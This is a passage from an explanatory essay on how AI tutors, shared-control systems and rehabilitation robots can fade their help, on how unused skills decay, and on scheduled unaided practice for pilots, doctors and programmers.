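One possible response is to require students to use the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low describe a companion experiment in one class that randomized both access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but the estimated effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecise. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

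Working programmers can avoid a restricted tutor even more easily, since they can usually switch back to an agent that does everything. More of them may keep using a tutor that relaxes its restrictions after a few attempts than one that never does. Hou and colleagues did not test this, because their participants could not choose between the tutors.

### Withdrawing help all at once

A simpler approach is to help people throughout a project and then withdraw the help at a fixed point. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (Kadir, 2026) describes a web application that does this for adults learning to design AI services for their workplaces. Learners write down their initial thoughts, study the course material, develop a specification with an AI coach, and record how they tested it. In the final stage, they apply what they have learned to a new scenario.

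When that stage begins, the software blocks the coach, hides the learner's earlier work, including the coach's hints, and prevents her from exporting the project. She regains access after she submits a response that meets a minimum length and confirms that it is her own work. A human facilitator can then compare the work she produced with help to the work she produced without it.

Praxis withdraws the coach at the same point for everyone, without estimating skill or reducing help gradually, and Kadir does not present it as adaptive fading. Some people may therefore lose the coach before they are ready, and others long after they stopped needing it. The advantage of this fixed withdrawal over CoMeT is that it produces something closer to an unaided attempt, since even CoMeT's lowest level of help identifies which decision the learner should think about.

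Kadir has tested the software in 120 scripted projects but has not tested its effect on people. All 3,990 checks gave the expected result, and the software refused every request for coaching during the final stage. These tests show that the restriction works inside Praxis, but it cannot stop someone from opening another chatbot, reading a copy of their earlier work or asking a colleague.

### Fading help over months

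CoMeT's rules operate within a single task, but an assistant that someone uses every day would have to reduce its help over months. Woollaston and colleagues argue that such an agent must distinguish completing a task from mastering the skill for the long term. They suggest removing prompts for intermediate steps based on the person's speed and accuracy on past tasks. That would work only if the agent also accounted for how much help the person had received, because someone who copies answers can be both fast and accurate.

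The agent would also have to allow for forgetting, which none of the four numbers in Bayesian knowledge tracing represents. If the estimated probability that a programmer had mastered a skill reached 0.98 in March and she did not use the skill again, the estimate would still be 0.98 in September. The agent should become less certain as time passes and ask her for another unaided attempt.

The agent would also have difficulty choosing what to ask about. Hou and colleagues could list the important decisions in a bus-fare program, but no one can do that in advance for every change to an online shop. The agent would have to find the decisions itself, and it might overlook one or ask about something trivial. It would withdraw its questions last, because the programmer also has to learn to find the right question herself. When customers are being charged twice, no one tells her that the fault depends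 on how the shop labels repeated payment requests.

For payment retries, the agent might first ask her to choose the reference that the shop attaches to each request. A few weeks later, it could describe what the whole retry function must do and leave her to write it. Later still, she could look for a fault in a copy of the code without hints, then try a similar exercise after a month away from it. If she failed, the agent would give more help next time.

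No one has tested a sequence like this. It also reduces help in large, uneven steps, because there is no obvious unit for measuring how much more help a finished function gives than a hint. But a machine that guides someone's movements can lower its force gradually.

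## Sharing control while a person learns a physical skill

A coding agent and its user take turns, but a person and a machine can steer a car at the same moment. Blended control, the simplest form of shared control, mixes the learner's action with the one that an expert controller would take:

action = α × expert's action + (1 − α) × learner's action

Here α is the level of assistance, from 0, where the learner has full control, to 1, where the machine does. If α is 0.8 and a novice racing driver turns the wheel 10 degrees when the expert would turn it 30, the car responds as if he had turned it 26. Some controls offer only separate choices, such as which of a spacecraft's engines to fire. The system can't average these, so it takes the expert's choice 80 per cent of the time and the learner's the rest.

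Blending keeps the car on the road, but it can also mislead the driver about his own steering. He turned the wheel only 10 degrees, which was much too little, and still came out of the bend safely, so he may conclude that 10 degrees was about right.

### Taking credit for the machine's corrections

People often fail to notice this kind of help. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students use two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the trials, the computer ignored roughly 42 per cent of key presses, all of them commands that would have turned the dot away from the square. Only one student noticed this pattern. The students felt more in control in these trials than when the computer carried out every command, but only when the dot took 0.4 seconds or longer to respond. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, they felt equally in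 control either way.

*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports two experiments in which a total of 60 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer removed varying amounts of their error. (Removing 80 per cent of the error has the same effect as blending with a perfect expert at α = 0.8.) People felt more in control when the computer removed a third of their error than when it removed none. Their sense of control did not fall significantly below the unaided level until the computer removed 95 per cent. They also tended to rate their own performance higher when they had more help.

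These experiments measured how much people felt in control, not how well they thought they would do alone, and the participants did not know they were being helped. But telling people about the help may not be enough. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which help increased people's sense of control even though they knew about it. A driver under blended control may therefore struggle to tell which parts of a good lap were his own work.

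### Reducing a robot's force as a patient improves

People recovering from strokes and spinal injuries may similarly let a rehabilitation robot do the work. In *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009) describe people with spinal cord injuries who used 60 per cent less energy when they walked in a fairly stiff robot than when therapists supported them by hand. In another study, stroke patients let a robot do more of the work of lifting their arms. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer call this slacking and suggest that it could reduce recovery, because effort seems to be essential for relearning a movement.

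Many engineers therefore aim for assistance as needed, which means giving only as much help as the patient needs to complete the movement. One type of rule adjusts the robot's force after each attempt:

next force = f × current force + g × error

The gain g sets how strongly the robot responds to errors, and the forgetting factor f sets how much of its force it keeps from one reach to the next. Suppose f is 0.9, g is 0.5 newtons per centimetre, and the robot supports a patient's arm with 10 newtons. If she reaches the target exactly, the force drops to 9 newtons, then to 8.1 after a second accurate reach. If she misses by 2 centimetres each time, it stays at 10. The force therefore falls unless her errors persist. If f were 1, the robot would keep applying the same force after her errors had disappeared, and she would never have to do more of the work.

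Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule like this by asking a robot to minimise a combination of two costs:

cost = ½ × error² + ½ × λ × force²

A larger λ penalizes force more heavily relative to error. People also reduce their muscular effort when errors are small, so the robot and the person can each do less while the other does the work. In the model, the robot's forgetting factor equals the person's divided by 1 + λK², where K is the stiffness of the leg. If the person keeps 90 per cent of their effort from one step to the next and λK² is 0.5, the robot keeps 60 per cent of its force. Since λ and K are positive, the robot always reduces its force faster than the person reduces their effort, which prevents the person from coming to rely on it.

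Emken and colleagues tested the rule on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. A robot pushed each person's left leg upwards to imitate an impairment, then helped them to counter the push. Ordinary steps vary in height, so a robot that responded to every deviation would never have stopped helping. Once the researchers made it ignore normal variation, its help faded to zero. So the rule can work when people adapt to an artificial disturbance, but stroke recovery is much slower and may involve different processes.

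There is some evidence that forgetting reduces slacking. When engineers added it to the robot that stroke patients had relied on to lift their arms, the patients worked harder and their errors increased only slightly. It is much less certain that they recover better as a result. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer found few direct comparisons of ways to control these robots, and the results were mixed. In one, patients made larger gains when the robot adapted to their performance, but the comparison group came from earlier records. Another found no significant difference between robots that assisted stroke patients' movements and those that resisted them.

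Fading has also helped people without injuries. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, children without disabilities practised driving a powered wheelchair along a line. Those who had steering guidance that gradually faded improved their accuracy more than those who practised without guidance.

### Overriding only costly mistakes

A rule that responds to the size of an error treats harmless and dangerous mistakes alike. Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, proposed a way to distinguish them, called Stochastic Q-Bumpers. It uses Q-values, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow from taking an action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The cost of a mistake is the difference between two of them:

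cost = Q-value of the expert's action − Q-value of the learner's action

If the learner's action would lose fewer points than a set threshold, it goes ahead. Above the threshold, the system may replace it with the expert's action, and the probability that it does so rises in proportion to the points that would be lost. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, and a student pilot's slight drift off course would lose 2 while a stall would lose 80. The system lets him drift and discover the consequences, but it will probably prevent the stall.

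Unlike blending, this method leaves small mistakes uncorrected, so the learner can connect them with their results. Bragg and Brunskill reported much better learning, with a high level of support, in several tasks including a complex flight-control task. However, the method needs accurate estimates of how serious each mistake would be. People may also find it hard to notice an override. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the computer also blocked only wrong commands, and people felt at least as much in control as before. A signal at each override might keep people from missing it, as long as they had time to take it in.

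### Guiding a learner towards useful practice

A system can also influence which situations the learner practises in. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, the gap between what someone can do alone and what they can do with help.

The method first estimates the learnability of each state the learner might be in. For a racing driver, a state consists of the car's position, angle and speed:

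learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The reward measures how well the task goes, and the system rescales the difference in reward with and without help to between 0 and 1. Learnability is high where help makes a large difference. It is low on a straight road, where the driver does about equally well with or without help, and in situations where he would crash either way.

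The system then generates several short paths that the car could take and scores each one:

score = w₁ × average learnability along the path + w₂ × reward

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the driver is approaching a tight bend. These are his two options:

| Path | Learnability | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual racing line | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Wider line | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The system chooses the wider line, although it is slower, because the driver should learn more from it. The system takes the first action on that line and then plans again.

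Finally, the system reduces its help in the most learnable states:

assistance = α × (1 − learnability)

With a base assistance of 0.8 and a learnability of 0.75, assistance falls to 0.2. If the novice from the first example now turns the wheel by 10 degrees when the expert would turn it by 30, the car responds as if he had turned it by 14. The machine corrects only a small part of his error, so the car runs wide and he can see that he turned too little.

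### Simulated landings

Srivastava and colleagues first tested Proximal State Nudging on simulated learners in LunarLander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. The learners were small neural networks that started with no skill and improved through trial and error over 300 attempts. The researchers compared the method with unassisted practice, ordinary blending, Bragg and Brunskill's method, and another form of shared control.

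Learners trained with Proximal State Nudging had the highest scores and the most successful landings when they flew unaided. They also crashed much less during training than learners that practised alone, and their assisted scores were similar to those from the other methods. The test ended around when learners that practised alone began to land successfully, so it shows faster early progress rather than a higher final level of skill.

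The simulation also leaves out the problem of misplaced credit, because in the published algorithm the simulated learner's experience includes the action that the system carried out. Human drivers feel how far they turned the wheel but not how far the machine turned it for them. The studies with people used a base assistance of 0.8, but the simulation used only 0.1 because stronger assistance made unaided performance worse without improving assisted performance.

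### Racing and parking in a simulator

Srivastava and colleagues then ran two studies in a driving simulator, each with 30 people divided equally among Proximal State Nudging, ordinary blending and practice alone. In the racing study, participants drove two laps of a two-mile track unaided, two practice laps with their assigned method, and two more laps unaided. In the parking study, they made two unaided attempts to park between two cars, four practice attempts, and four more unaided attempts. Two of those last four started at an angle that participants had not faced in their first two attempts.

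The results for Proximal State Nudging were:

| | Racing | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided improvement, compared with blending | About five times the gain in lap time | Larger gain, more than sevenfold from unfamiliar angles |
| Unaided improvement, compared with practice alone | Smaller gain in lap time, but smoother driving and a path closer to an expert's | Larger gain, mainly from unfamiliar angles |
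| Collisions during practice, compared with blending | Similarly low | More |
| Collisions during practice, compared with practice alone | Less than half as many | Less than 60% as many |

The results support the claim that Proximal State Nudging can be safer than practising alone and can teach more than ordinary blending. But the headline figures, a gain of up to seven times and half as many collisions, don't reflect some less favourable results. People who practised racing alone improved their lap times significantly more, and ordinary blending prevented more collisions in parking.

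Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the people who practised racing alone focused on lap time and neglected other aspects of good driving. This is possible, but the researchers had told everyone to drive as fast as they could, so lap time was the clearest measure of their success. A learner who wants to be fast might reasonably accept some collisions in a simulator, but would have a much stronger reason to choose the assisted practice on a real track.

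The sevenfold gain in parking should also be interpreted with care. Coping with a new starting angle is a good sign of learning, because people cannot repeat the movements they have just practised. But each group had only ten people, and a ratio can look large when the comparison group barely improves. The advantage was much less clear from the familiar angle.

The parking study may also provide little evidence about tailoring practice to the learner. Srivastava and colleagues estimated learnability in advance from 272 attempts by 17 other novices and treated it as fixed. They also gave every path the same reward, so the choice of path depended on learnability alone. The most learnable place to begin parking was directly in front of the gap, and the method may have guided everyone to roughly the same spot. Participants could have improved because they learned a good starting position, regardless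 of what the learnability estimate contributed. The driving results also don't show whether tapering the assistance helped, because no group received only the guidance or only the taper.

Srivastava and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but their studies tested whether students improved at unfamiliar tasks within about an hour. They did not test whether experienced drivers kept their skills or whether the students' improvement lasted.

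Shared control compared more favourably with practice alone in an earlier study on the same simulated track, by some of the same researchers. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) tested Z-COACH, which uses the gap between each person's assisted and unaided driving to choose a skill for them to practise. It then gives the learner full control of the steering, brake or throttle while the machine provides 80 per cent of the control of the other two. After five minutes of practice, people coached this way cut their lap times by an average of 29 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for those who practised alone.

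Giving the learner full control of one pedal may have worked better because the learner could see exactly what their own foot did. The two studies also differed in how long people practised and in how the machine helped, so this explanation needs a direct test. Participants found Z-COACH more demanding than ordinary blending. One person did not feel their steering improve during practice but was sure afterwards that it had.

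### When a large gap is a poor guide

Both methods assume that people learn most where help makes the largest difference. The Z-COACH study offers some support for this. A professional racing coach watched videos of 20 drivers and ranked the skills each should practise first. For drivers who had received strong assistance, the gap between assisted and unaided performance matched the coach's rankings with more than 90 per cent accuracy. A version of the measure that ignored assisted performance was less accurate. However, agreement with a coach doesn't show that people learn most from the skills the measure selects. The coach also ranked braking first for only two drivers, so there was less variation to predict than there could have been with three skills.

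A large gap between the driver's performance with and without help may only mean that the machine can handle a situation the learner isn't ready for. Proximal State Nudging gives a low score to a state where the driver fails even with help, but a strong machine can get him through many states that are still far beyond his ability. A better machine would widen the gap in those states even if the driver had not changed. The system would then guide him towards those states and reduce its help when he got there.

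Researchers who train AI agents have studied a similar problem. They often choose training tasks by regret, which *TRACED* (2025) defines as the expected reward of the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) minus that of the agent's own policy. But tasks with high regret may not help an agent learn at all (*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, 2025). In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed that learning can stall when training keeps returning to tasks whose regret cannot fall any further.

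An alternative is to choose tasks that the agent sometimes solves but sometimes fails, as Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, did. If p is the probability of success without help, the measure is p(1 − p), which is highest when the learner succeeds half the time. The two measures can rank the same tasks in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

| | Succeeds alone | Succeeds with help | Gap | p(1 − p) |
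|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast double bend | 10% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Slower single bend | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The driver should practise the double bend if the choice is based on the gap, but start with the single bend if it is based on p(1 − p). The single bend seems more sensible for a novice. But p(1 − p) is also imperfect, because it would give the highest score to a task whose outcome was as random as a coin toss. Results from AI agents also may not carry over to people, who can learn from an explanation or recognise why an attempt failed.

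A robot can show someone a better strategy without making them able to perform it. In *Learning to perform a new movement with robotic assistance*, a robot moved people's hands through the best way to stop a swinging pendulum, which depends on two precisely timed pushes. People who had this guidance were more willing to try the technique themselves, but they did not learn significantly faster than people who had no guidance, perhaps because the technique was too difficult to master.

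Researchers could test the assumption directly by measuring the gap and the unaided success rate for many situations. They would then randomly assign learners to practise situations that score highly on one measure or the other, and test everyone without help a week later.

### Applying the method to coding and writing

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that Proximal State Nudging could extend to coding, where an AI might provide a whole function, a line or part of a word. Designers could then vary help in smaller steps than conversational tutors do when they reduce their hints as learners respond. But several parts of the method would have to change to work for coding.

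A car can average its steering angle with the driver's, but an AI cannot average its version of a function with a programmer's. It would have to divide the work, for example by writing the tests and leaving the function to her. This could make credit easier to assign, since software can record who wrote each line. But she would still have to look at the record, and students who used a coding agent had trouble recognising their own program.

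The method also needs an expert to imitate and a reward it can calculate. For many routine programming tasks, a coding agent could act as the expert, and passing tests could form part of the reward. But a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. The consequences may not appear for months, whereas a driver finds out within seconds that he has taken a bend badly. The method is even harder to apply to writing, because two good essays on the same subject can have almost nothing in common. If the system rewarded a writer for resembling the AI's version, it could teach her to abandon her own style.

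For writing, a teacher or the writer might have to set a narrower goal, such as making an argument easier to follow. The AI could then leave that part of the revision to the writer and ask readers to compare the drafts. Their comparisons would provide a usable measure of one skill without requiring the AI to decide what the best essay would be.

Estimating learnability would also be difficult. A racing car's state can be described with nine numbers, and the driver passes the same bend on every lap. A programmer rarely meets the same problem twice, and her chance of solving it depends on what she knows about the whole project. An agent would have to group similar tasks, such as handling failed payments, and compare her results with and without help. It could do this only if she sometimes did those tasks alone.

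## Scheduled practice without AI for people already skilled

Tutoring software and shared controls reduce their help as a learner improves, until the learner can do the work alone. The programmer who maintains the payment system could already work alone before she used an agent. To keep that skill, she has to do some of the work herself from time to time, even though the agent could do it faster.

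Unlike a learner, a skilled person who delegates all her work to an AI makes no mistakes that a tutor could respond to, so she has to practice on a fixed schedule or when occasional tests show her skill slipping. How often she needs to practice depends on how quickly the skill decays.

### How quickly unused skills decay

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies that trained people and tested them again after a period without practice. People lost almost nothing within a day. After more than a year they had lost about 1.3 standard deviations, so a typical person would score below roughly nine in ten of those tested straight after training. (The paper also describes this as performing at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level, which misreads the statistic and makes the loss sound much smaller.)

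People lost more skill on cognitive tasks (an average of 1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay on more mentally demanding tasks. Arthur and colleagues found that people retained tasks with a fixed sequence, such as preflight checks, better than open-ended tasks, but the other review found the opposite.

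The average loss Arthur and colleagues report doesn't increase steadily with time. It was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months, probably because different studies, with different tasks, covered each interval. Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the data, and only three results came from gaps of more than a year.

A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports about skills that involve movement. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. These are probably the best general estimates available, but they describe the loss of skills people had just learned in a study. A programmer with fifteen years' experience may forget more slowly, and debugging involves almost no movement.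 She also still gets some exposure from reading the agent's code every day.

### Hand-flying and the thinking behind it

Airline pilots similarly supervise automation that does most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to move the controls, switched off.

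The pilots were a little rusty at flying by hand but mostly did it well. They had much more trouble navigating without the computer that normally tracks the route. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Nearly all could still operate the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

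Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots about such failures. These are the numbers of pilots, out of 16, who responded in each way:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

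Pilots sometimes made errors even when they noticed a fault. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they left their assigned altitude, and 15 followed the false airspeed reading until the stall warning went off. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

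About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but some pilots may be less attentive in general, which would explain both the wandering and the errors.

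The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not whether automation had weakened them. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, while their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of a flight deteriorated significantly.

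For the programmer, typing correct code is probably more like hand-flying, and working out where a payment went wrong is more like navigation. If so, her practice sessions should focus on diagnosis.

### Taking away the accounting software

Office workers can also fail to notice what they no longer know. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an accounting firm that had used a specialised program for more than a decade to calculate depreciation on its assets. After replacing the program in 2015, the firm could not carry out one of its own processes.

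The accountants could not say which features the new system needed because they did not know everything the old one did. One omitted feature, which someone had called a luxury, allocated depreciation differences to the firm's assets. For at least a year, no one noticed that this work was not being done. They found out when figures in the balance sheet did not match.

The evidence that the accountants forgot how to do several routine tasks is thinner than Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* suggests. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues relied on interviews and did not test anyone's ability. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems. One of the two accountants among them had lost skills, but the other had never done the work by hand.

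The accountants recovered by comparing their own calculations with the old program's reports, writing manuals together and taking courses. For the hardest cases, they paid the old program's supplier for advice. The program had included explanations of its procedures, but the accountants had rarely read them while it did the work. If they had calculated a few assets by hand each year and compared their results with the program's, they might have found the gaps in their knowledge while they still had the program.

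### Returning a task for ten minutes

Taking a task back from a machine, even briefly, can make people better at supervising it afterwards, as Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Their participants spent three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel themselves while an automated system monitored the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed, but they usually missed the failures during the first 40 minutes.

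In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures did so. A comparison group left the task automated throughout. After the automation resumed, the first two groups detected significantly more failures.

This is evidence that people monitored the automation better, but it doesn't show that they kept their skills. Ninety minutes is too short for much forgetting, and the researchers measured whether people noticed the automation's failures, not how well they did its job. To test skill, researchers would have to follow people for months and then test them with the automation switched off. Hilburn writes in *Dynamic Decision Aiding* that the evidence that such temporary returns to manual control benefit either monitoring or manual skill is preliminary and generally comes from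 control and monitoring tasks.

The programmer needs both vigilance, which might help her notice the double charges an hour sooner, and the skill to find their cause.

### A toy model of practice intervals

A simple model can show how a practice schedule might follow from a rate of decay. The numbers in it are invented:

retention = exp(−t/120)

Here t is the number of days since the programmer last practised, and retention is the share of her full skill that remains. To keep retention above 80 per cent, she has to practise again before t reaches 120 × ln(1/0.8), which is about 27 days.

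Suppose each practice session restores her skill completely and makes it last 50% longer, so that 120 days becomes 180. The next gap can be 180 × ln(1/0.8), or about 40 days, and the one after that about 60 days. An experienced person might therefore need to practice less and less often to stay at the same level.

The schedule depends heavily on the assumed starting rate and shape of the decline. In this model, half of the skill disappears in 83 days, much faster than the 6.5 months that *Procedural skill retention and decay* reports for accuracy. To match that figure, the model's time constant would have to rise from 120 to about 285 days, which would make the first gap 64 days. If skill declined in a straight line and still took 6.5 months to halve, the first gap would be about 79 days.

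The model also assumes that one session is enough to restore the programmer's skill fully. If practice restored it to only 95 per cent and did not slow its decay, the next gap would shrink from 27 days to 21. The model treats debugging as a single skill, although the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had kept some flying skills much better than others. It doesn't specify how long or difficult a session should be. It also leaves out changes in the code, which could leave her unprepared even if she forgot nothing. The 80 per cent limit is arbitrary, and may be too low for an emergency and needlessly high for routine work.

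A more practical approach would be to start with monthly sessions, then wait longer before the next one if she finds a fault quickly and less time if she gets stuck.

### Rules for pilots and proposals for doctors

Aviation regulators have gone furthest in recommending regular manual practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Flightpath Management* (2022) encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. It also suggests practising with different combinations of the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle switched off. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reports that when the agency proposed this guidance, it was concerned that pilots might not be proficient enough when they suddenly had to take manual control. A separate FAA safety alert (2022) recommends including manual flying in operating policies,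 training and proficiency checks.

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) makes non-mandatory recommendations and, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, advises pilots to assess the risks before flying manually.

The evidence for these recommendations is mostly indirect. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory published through ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, reports a survey with 5,650 respondents. The survey's results include the view that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but an opinion survey cannot show how much practice prevents the loss. The FAA's safety alert lists Casner and colleagues' study as related guidance, but that study did not compare pilots who practised more with similar pilots who practised less.

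Casner and colleagues' results also suggest that flying by hand is not enough practice, because a pilot who steers while a computer navigates is practising the skill that lasts better. Casner and colleagues recommend either more frequent practice in navigating and diagnosing failures, or more active monitoring of the automation. They doubt whether people can keep up such monitoring, since it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

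In medicine, the ideas are newer and the evidence is weaker. Margondai and colleagues propose scheduled practice without AI for clinicians and regular rotations without algorithms for military operators. Commanders would treat the operators' unaided scores as a measure of readiness, alongside the condition of equipment. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet shown that any intervention prevents long-term loss of skill. Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, told Scientific American in 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

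The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that AI-free sessions are enough. If AI caused the fall in the doctors' detection rate, their frequent work without AI did not prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed, or a reason to concentrate when they know they will have AI again the next day.

Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people think before or while they saw an AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, though they found this harder and liked it less. The experiment measured decisions made with AI during a single session, so it doesn't show that clinicians would be better at working alone a year later.

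### Choosing which skills to keep

No one has time to practise everything a machine can do. In their later paper on the accounting firm, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that keeping up obsolete skills takes time away from learning more useful ones.

The programmer is accountable for the whole payment system, so even practising only the work she is accountable for would leave her with a long list. She could shorten it by considering how quickly she would need to relearn each skill. The accountants could take courses and rebuild their process over months, but a pilot with a false airspeed reading has to act at once. Finding the cause of a double charge and restoring the last working version of the shop are urgent, so she should practise them. If she forgets how to convert data between formats, she can look it up.

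She should also consider whether she would notice a mistake. No one noticed the accountants' missing allocations because no one remembered that the work existed. A person may need to keep enough skill to check a result even if she never expects to produce it herself. The firm's accounting manager disliked losing the old software, but he thought that returning to manual work had made people better at questioning a number that looked wrong.

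A team can divide up the remaining skills. For example, two programmers can regularly practise diagnosing payment faults while two others practise recovering the database. This protects the company without everyone having to practise everything, as long as at least one person from each pair is available in an emergency.

### Practising on a simulation

The programmer should practise on a separate copy of the shop rather than the real one. A colleague could plant a fault in the copy and give her an afternoon to find it without the agent. The fault should be different each time, and she should not know where it is, because rehearsing the same failure might teach her only how to fix that one.

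Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators may be enough to maintain skills such as navigation. This is encouraging for other mostly mental work, where a simulation has to require the same decisions as the real task but does not have to reproduce the feel of a machine. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost much less skill when the later test closely matched the conditions in which they had learned (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 2.07), although the 2.07 figure rests on only four results.

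For some jobs, a simulation covers only part of the skill. A doctor could practise spotting growths in recorded colonoscopies and check her answers against an expert's findings. But she would not be steering the camera or deciding where to look, both of which affect whether a growth appears on screen.

### Who bears the lost output

If the programmer practises for half a day every 27 days, she spends about 2.6 per cent of her working time maintaining one skill. Five skills on the same schedule would take 13 per cent. Practising less often would reduce this time, as would Parasuraman and colleagues' method of returning work only to people whose performance has slipped.

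The employer gets most of the benefit from practice, since it avoids a long failure that no one can fix. But if it judges programmers by how much they produce, each of them has a reason to skip practice and hope that someone else is on shift when an emergency happens. Many developers in METR's second experiment were already unwilling to do half of their work without AI. An employer that wants its staff to keep a skill should count practice as paid work and lower its targets to make time for it. This is harder for a business with little money to spare. The manager who valued the return to manual accounting also said that profit margins in his industry were so thin that automation was the right choice.

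In medicine, practicing without AI may put patients at risk. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as it did in the randomized trials, a patient examined during an AI-free session may be more likely to leave with one undetected. The practice mainly benefits future patients, on days when the AI fails or is unavailable. A hospital can avoid this trade-off by using simulations, or by asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Either way, doctors have to use their own judgement while patients still get the AI's help.

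## Feedback on how much work the user hands over

Another approach is to show people how much of their work they give the AI, so that they can choose differently next time. Unlike scheduled practice, which takes the AI away for a few hours at a time, this leaves it switched on. The programmer might learn that she asked the agent for a complete fix for each of the last nine payment faults without first suggesting a cause.

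To produce such a message, the system records what she asked for and classifies how much of the work the AI did. Before her next request, it shows her how that affected her practice. She can still get a complete answer whenever she asks.

### Recording who did which part

People can't reliably remember how much work they hand over to AI. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tried to recall whether they or an AI had produced their ideas and text. They did worst when they had mixed their own work with the AI's, and they were overconfident. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's impressions of their AI use with their usage records. Participants had underestimated how often they relied on AI for subjective personal questions. Many resolved to cut down, though they may not have done so.

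Deciding what to record is harder. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, a tool for people who write with AI agents. The writer puts a request such as "shorten" beside a passage, and Reactant stores the request with the text before and after the change, so a co-author can see which request produced a sentence. Xiao argues that labelling text "human" or "AI" is too crude when one person drafts a paragraph and an AI proofreads and then shortens it. Programmers in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling the AI's code from their own, and one wanted to see which prompts had produced which sections.

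Even a detailed record of the text may not show who did the thinking. Reactant treats any change made outside it as manual, whether the writer typed the words or pasted them from another chatbot. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a peer review that a person started can contain an insight that came from an AI. People may also disagree with the record, as some did in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing.

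Suppose the agent tells the programmer that the shop creates a new reference for every payment request, and she types the five-line fix. A record of who wrote the code would credit her with all five lines, although the agent did the diagnosis she needed to practise. A record of what she asked the agent to do would be more useful.

### Four levels of help and a three-part message

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues used such a record in *Designing Against Deskilling*, the experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a fractions test. Participants worked through ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each. They then answered six new questions without AI.

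The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One group practised without AI, and the other four had an AI assistant. Of those four, one also got feedback, one got a points scheme that rewarded people for doing more themselves, one got both, and one got neither. By default, the assistant explained the method and left the arithmetic to the user, but it gave the complete answer to anyone who explicitly asked for it.

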